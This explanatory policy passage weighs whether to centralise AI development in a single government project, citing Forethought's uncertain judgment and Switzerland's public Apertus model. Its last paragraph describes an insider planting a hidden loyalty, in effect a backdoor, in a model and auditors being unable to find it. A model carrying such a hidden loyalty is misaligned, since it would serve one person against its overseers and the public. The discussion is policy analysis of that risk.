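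Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development in a single project would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. It acknowledges that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies and might protect models better from theft. The project might also provoke China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the models. Nobody has good evidence on which effects would outweigh the others, because no government has tried such a project.

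Governments could instead build public models without taking over the private ones. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, which public institutions developed on public supercomputers. According to Schneier on Security, Apertus is more transparent than the leading commercial models but can't match their performance. It therefore does little yet to restrain a founder with a far better model, but it also gives officials no power over private firms.

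A national monopoly would not remove the risk from insiders either, since the laboratory's managers and engineers would still control how they trained its models. One of them could plant a hidden loyalty in a model, with or without the president's help. Today an outside auditor might borrow experts or AI tools from a rival firm to look for that loyalty, but putting every leading developer in the same laboratory might leave nobody outside it with the skill to find it.
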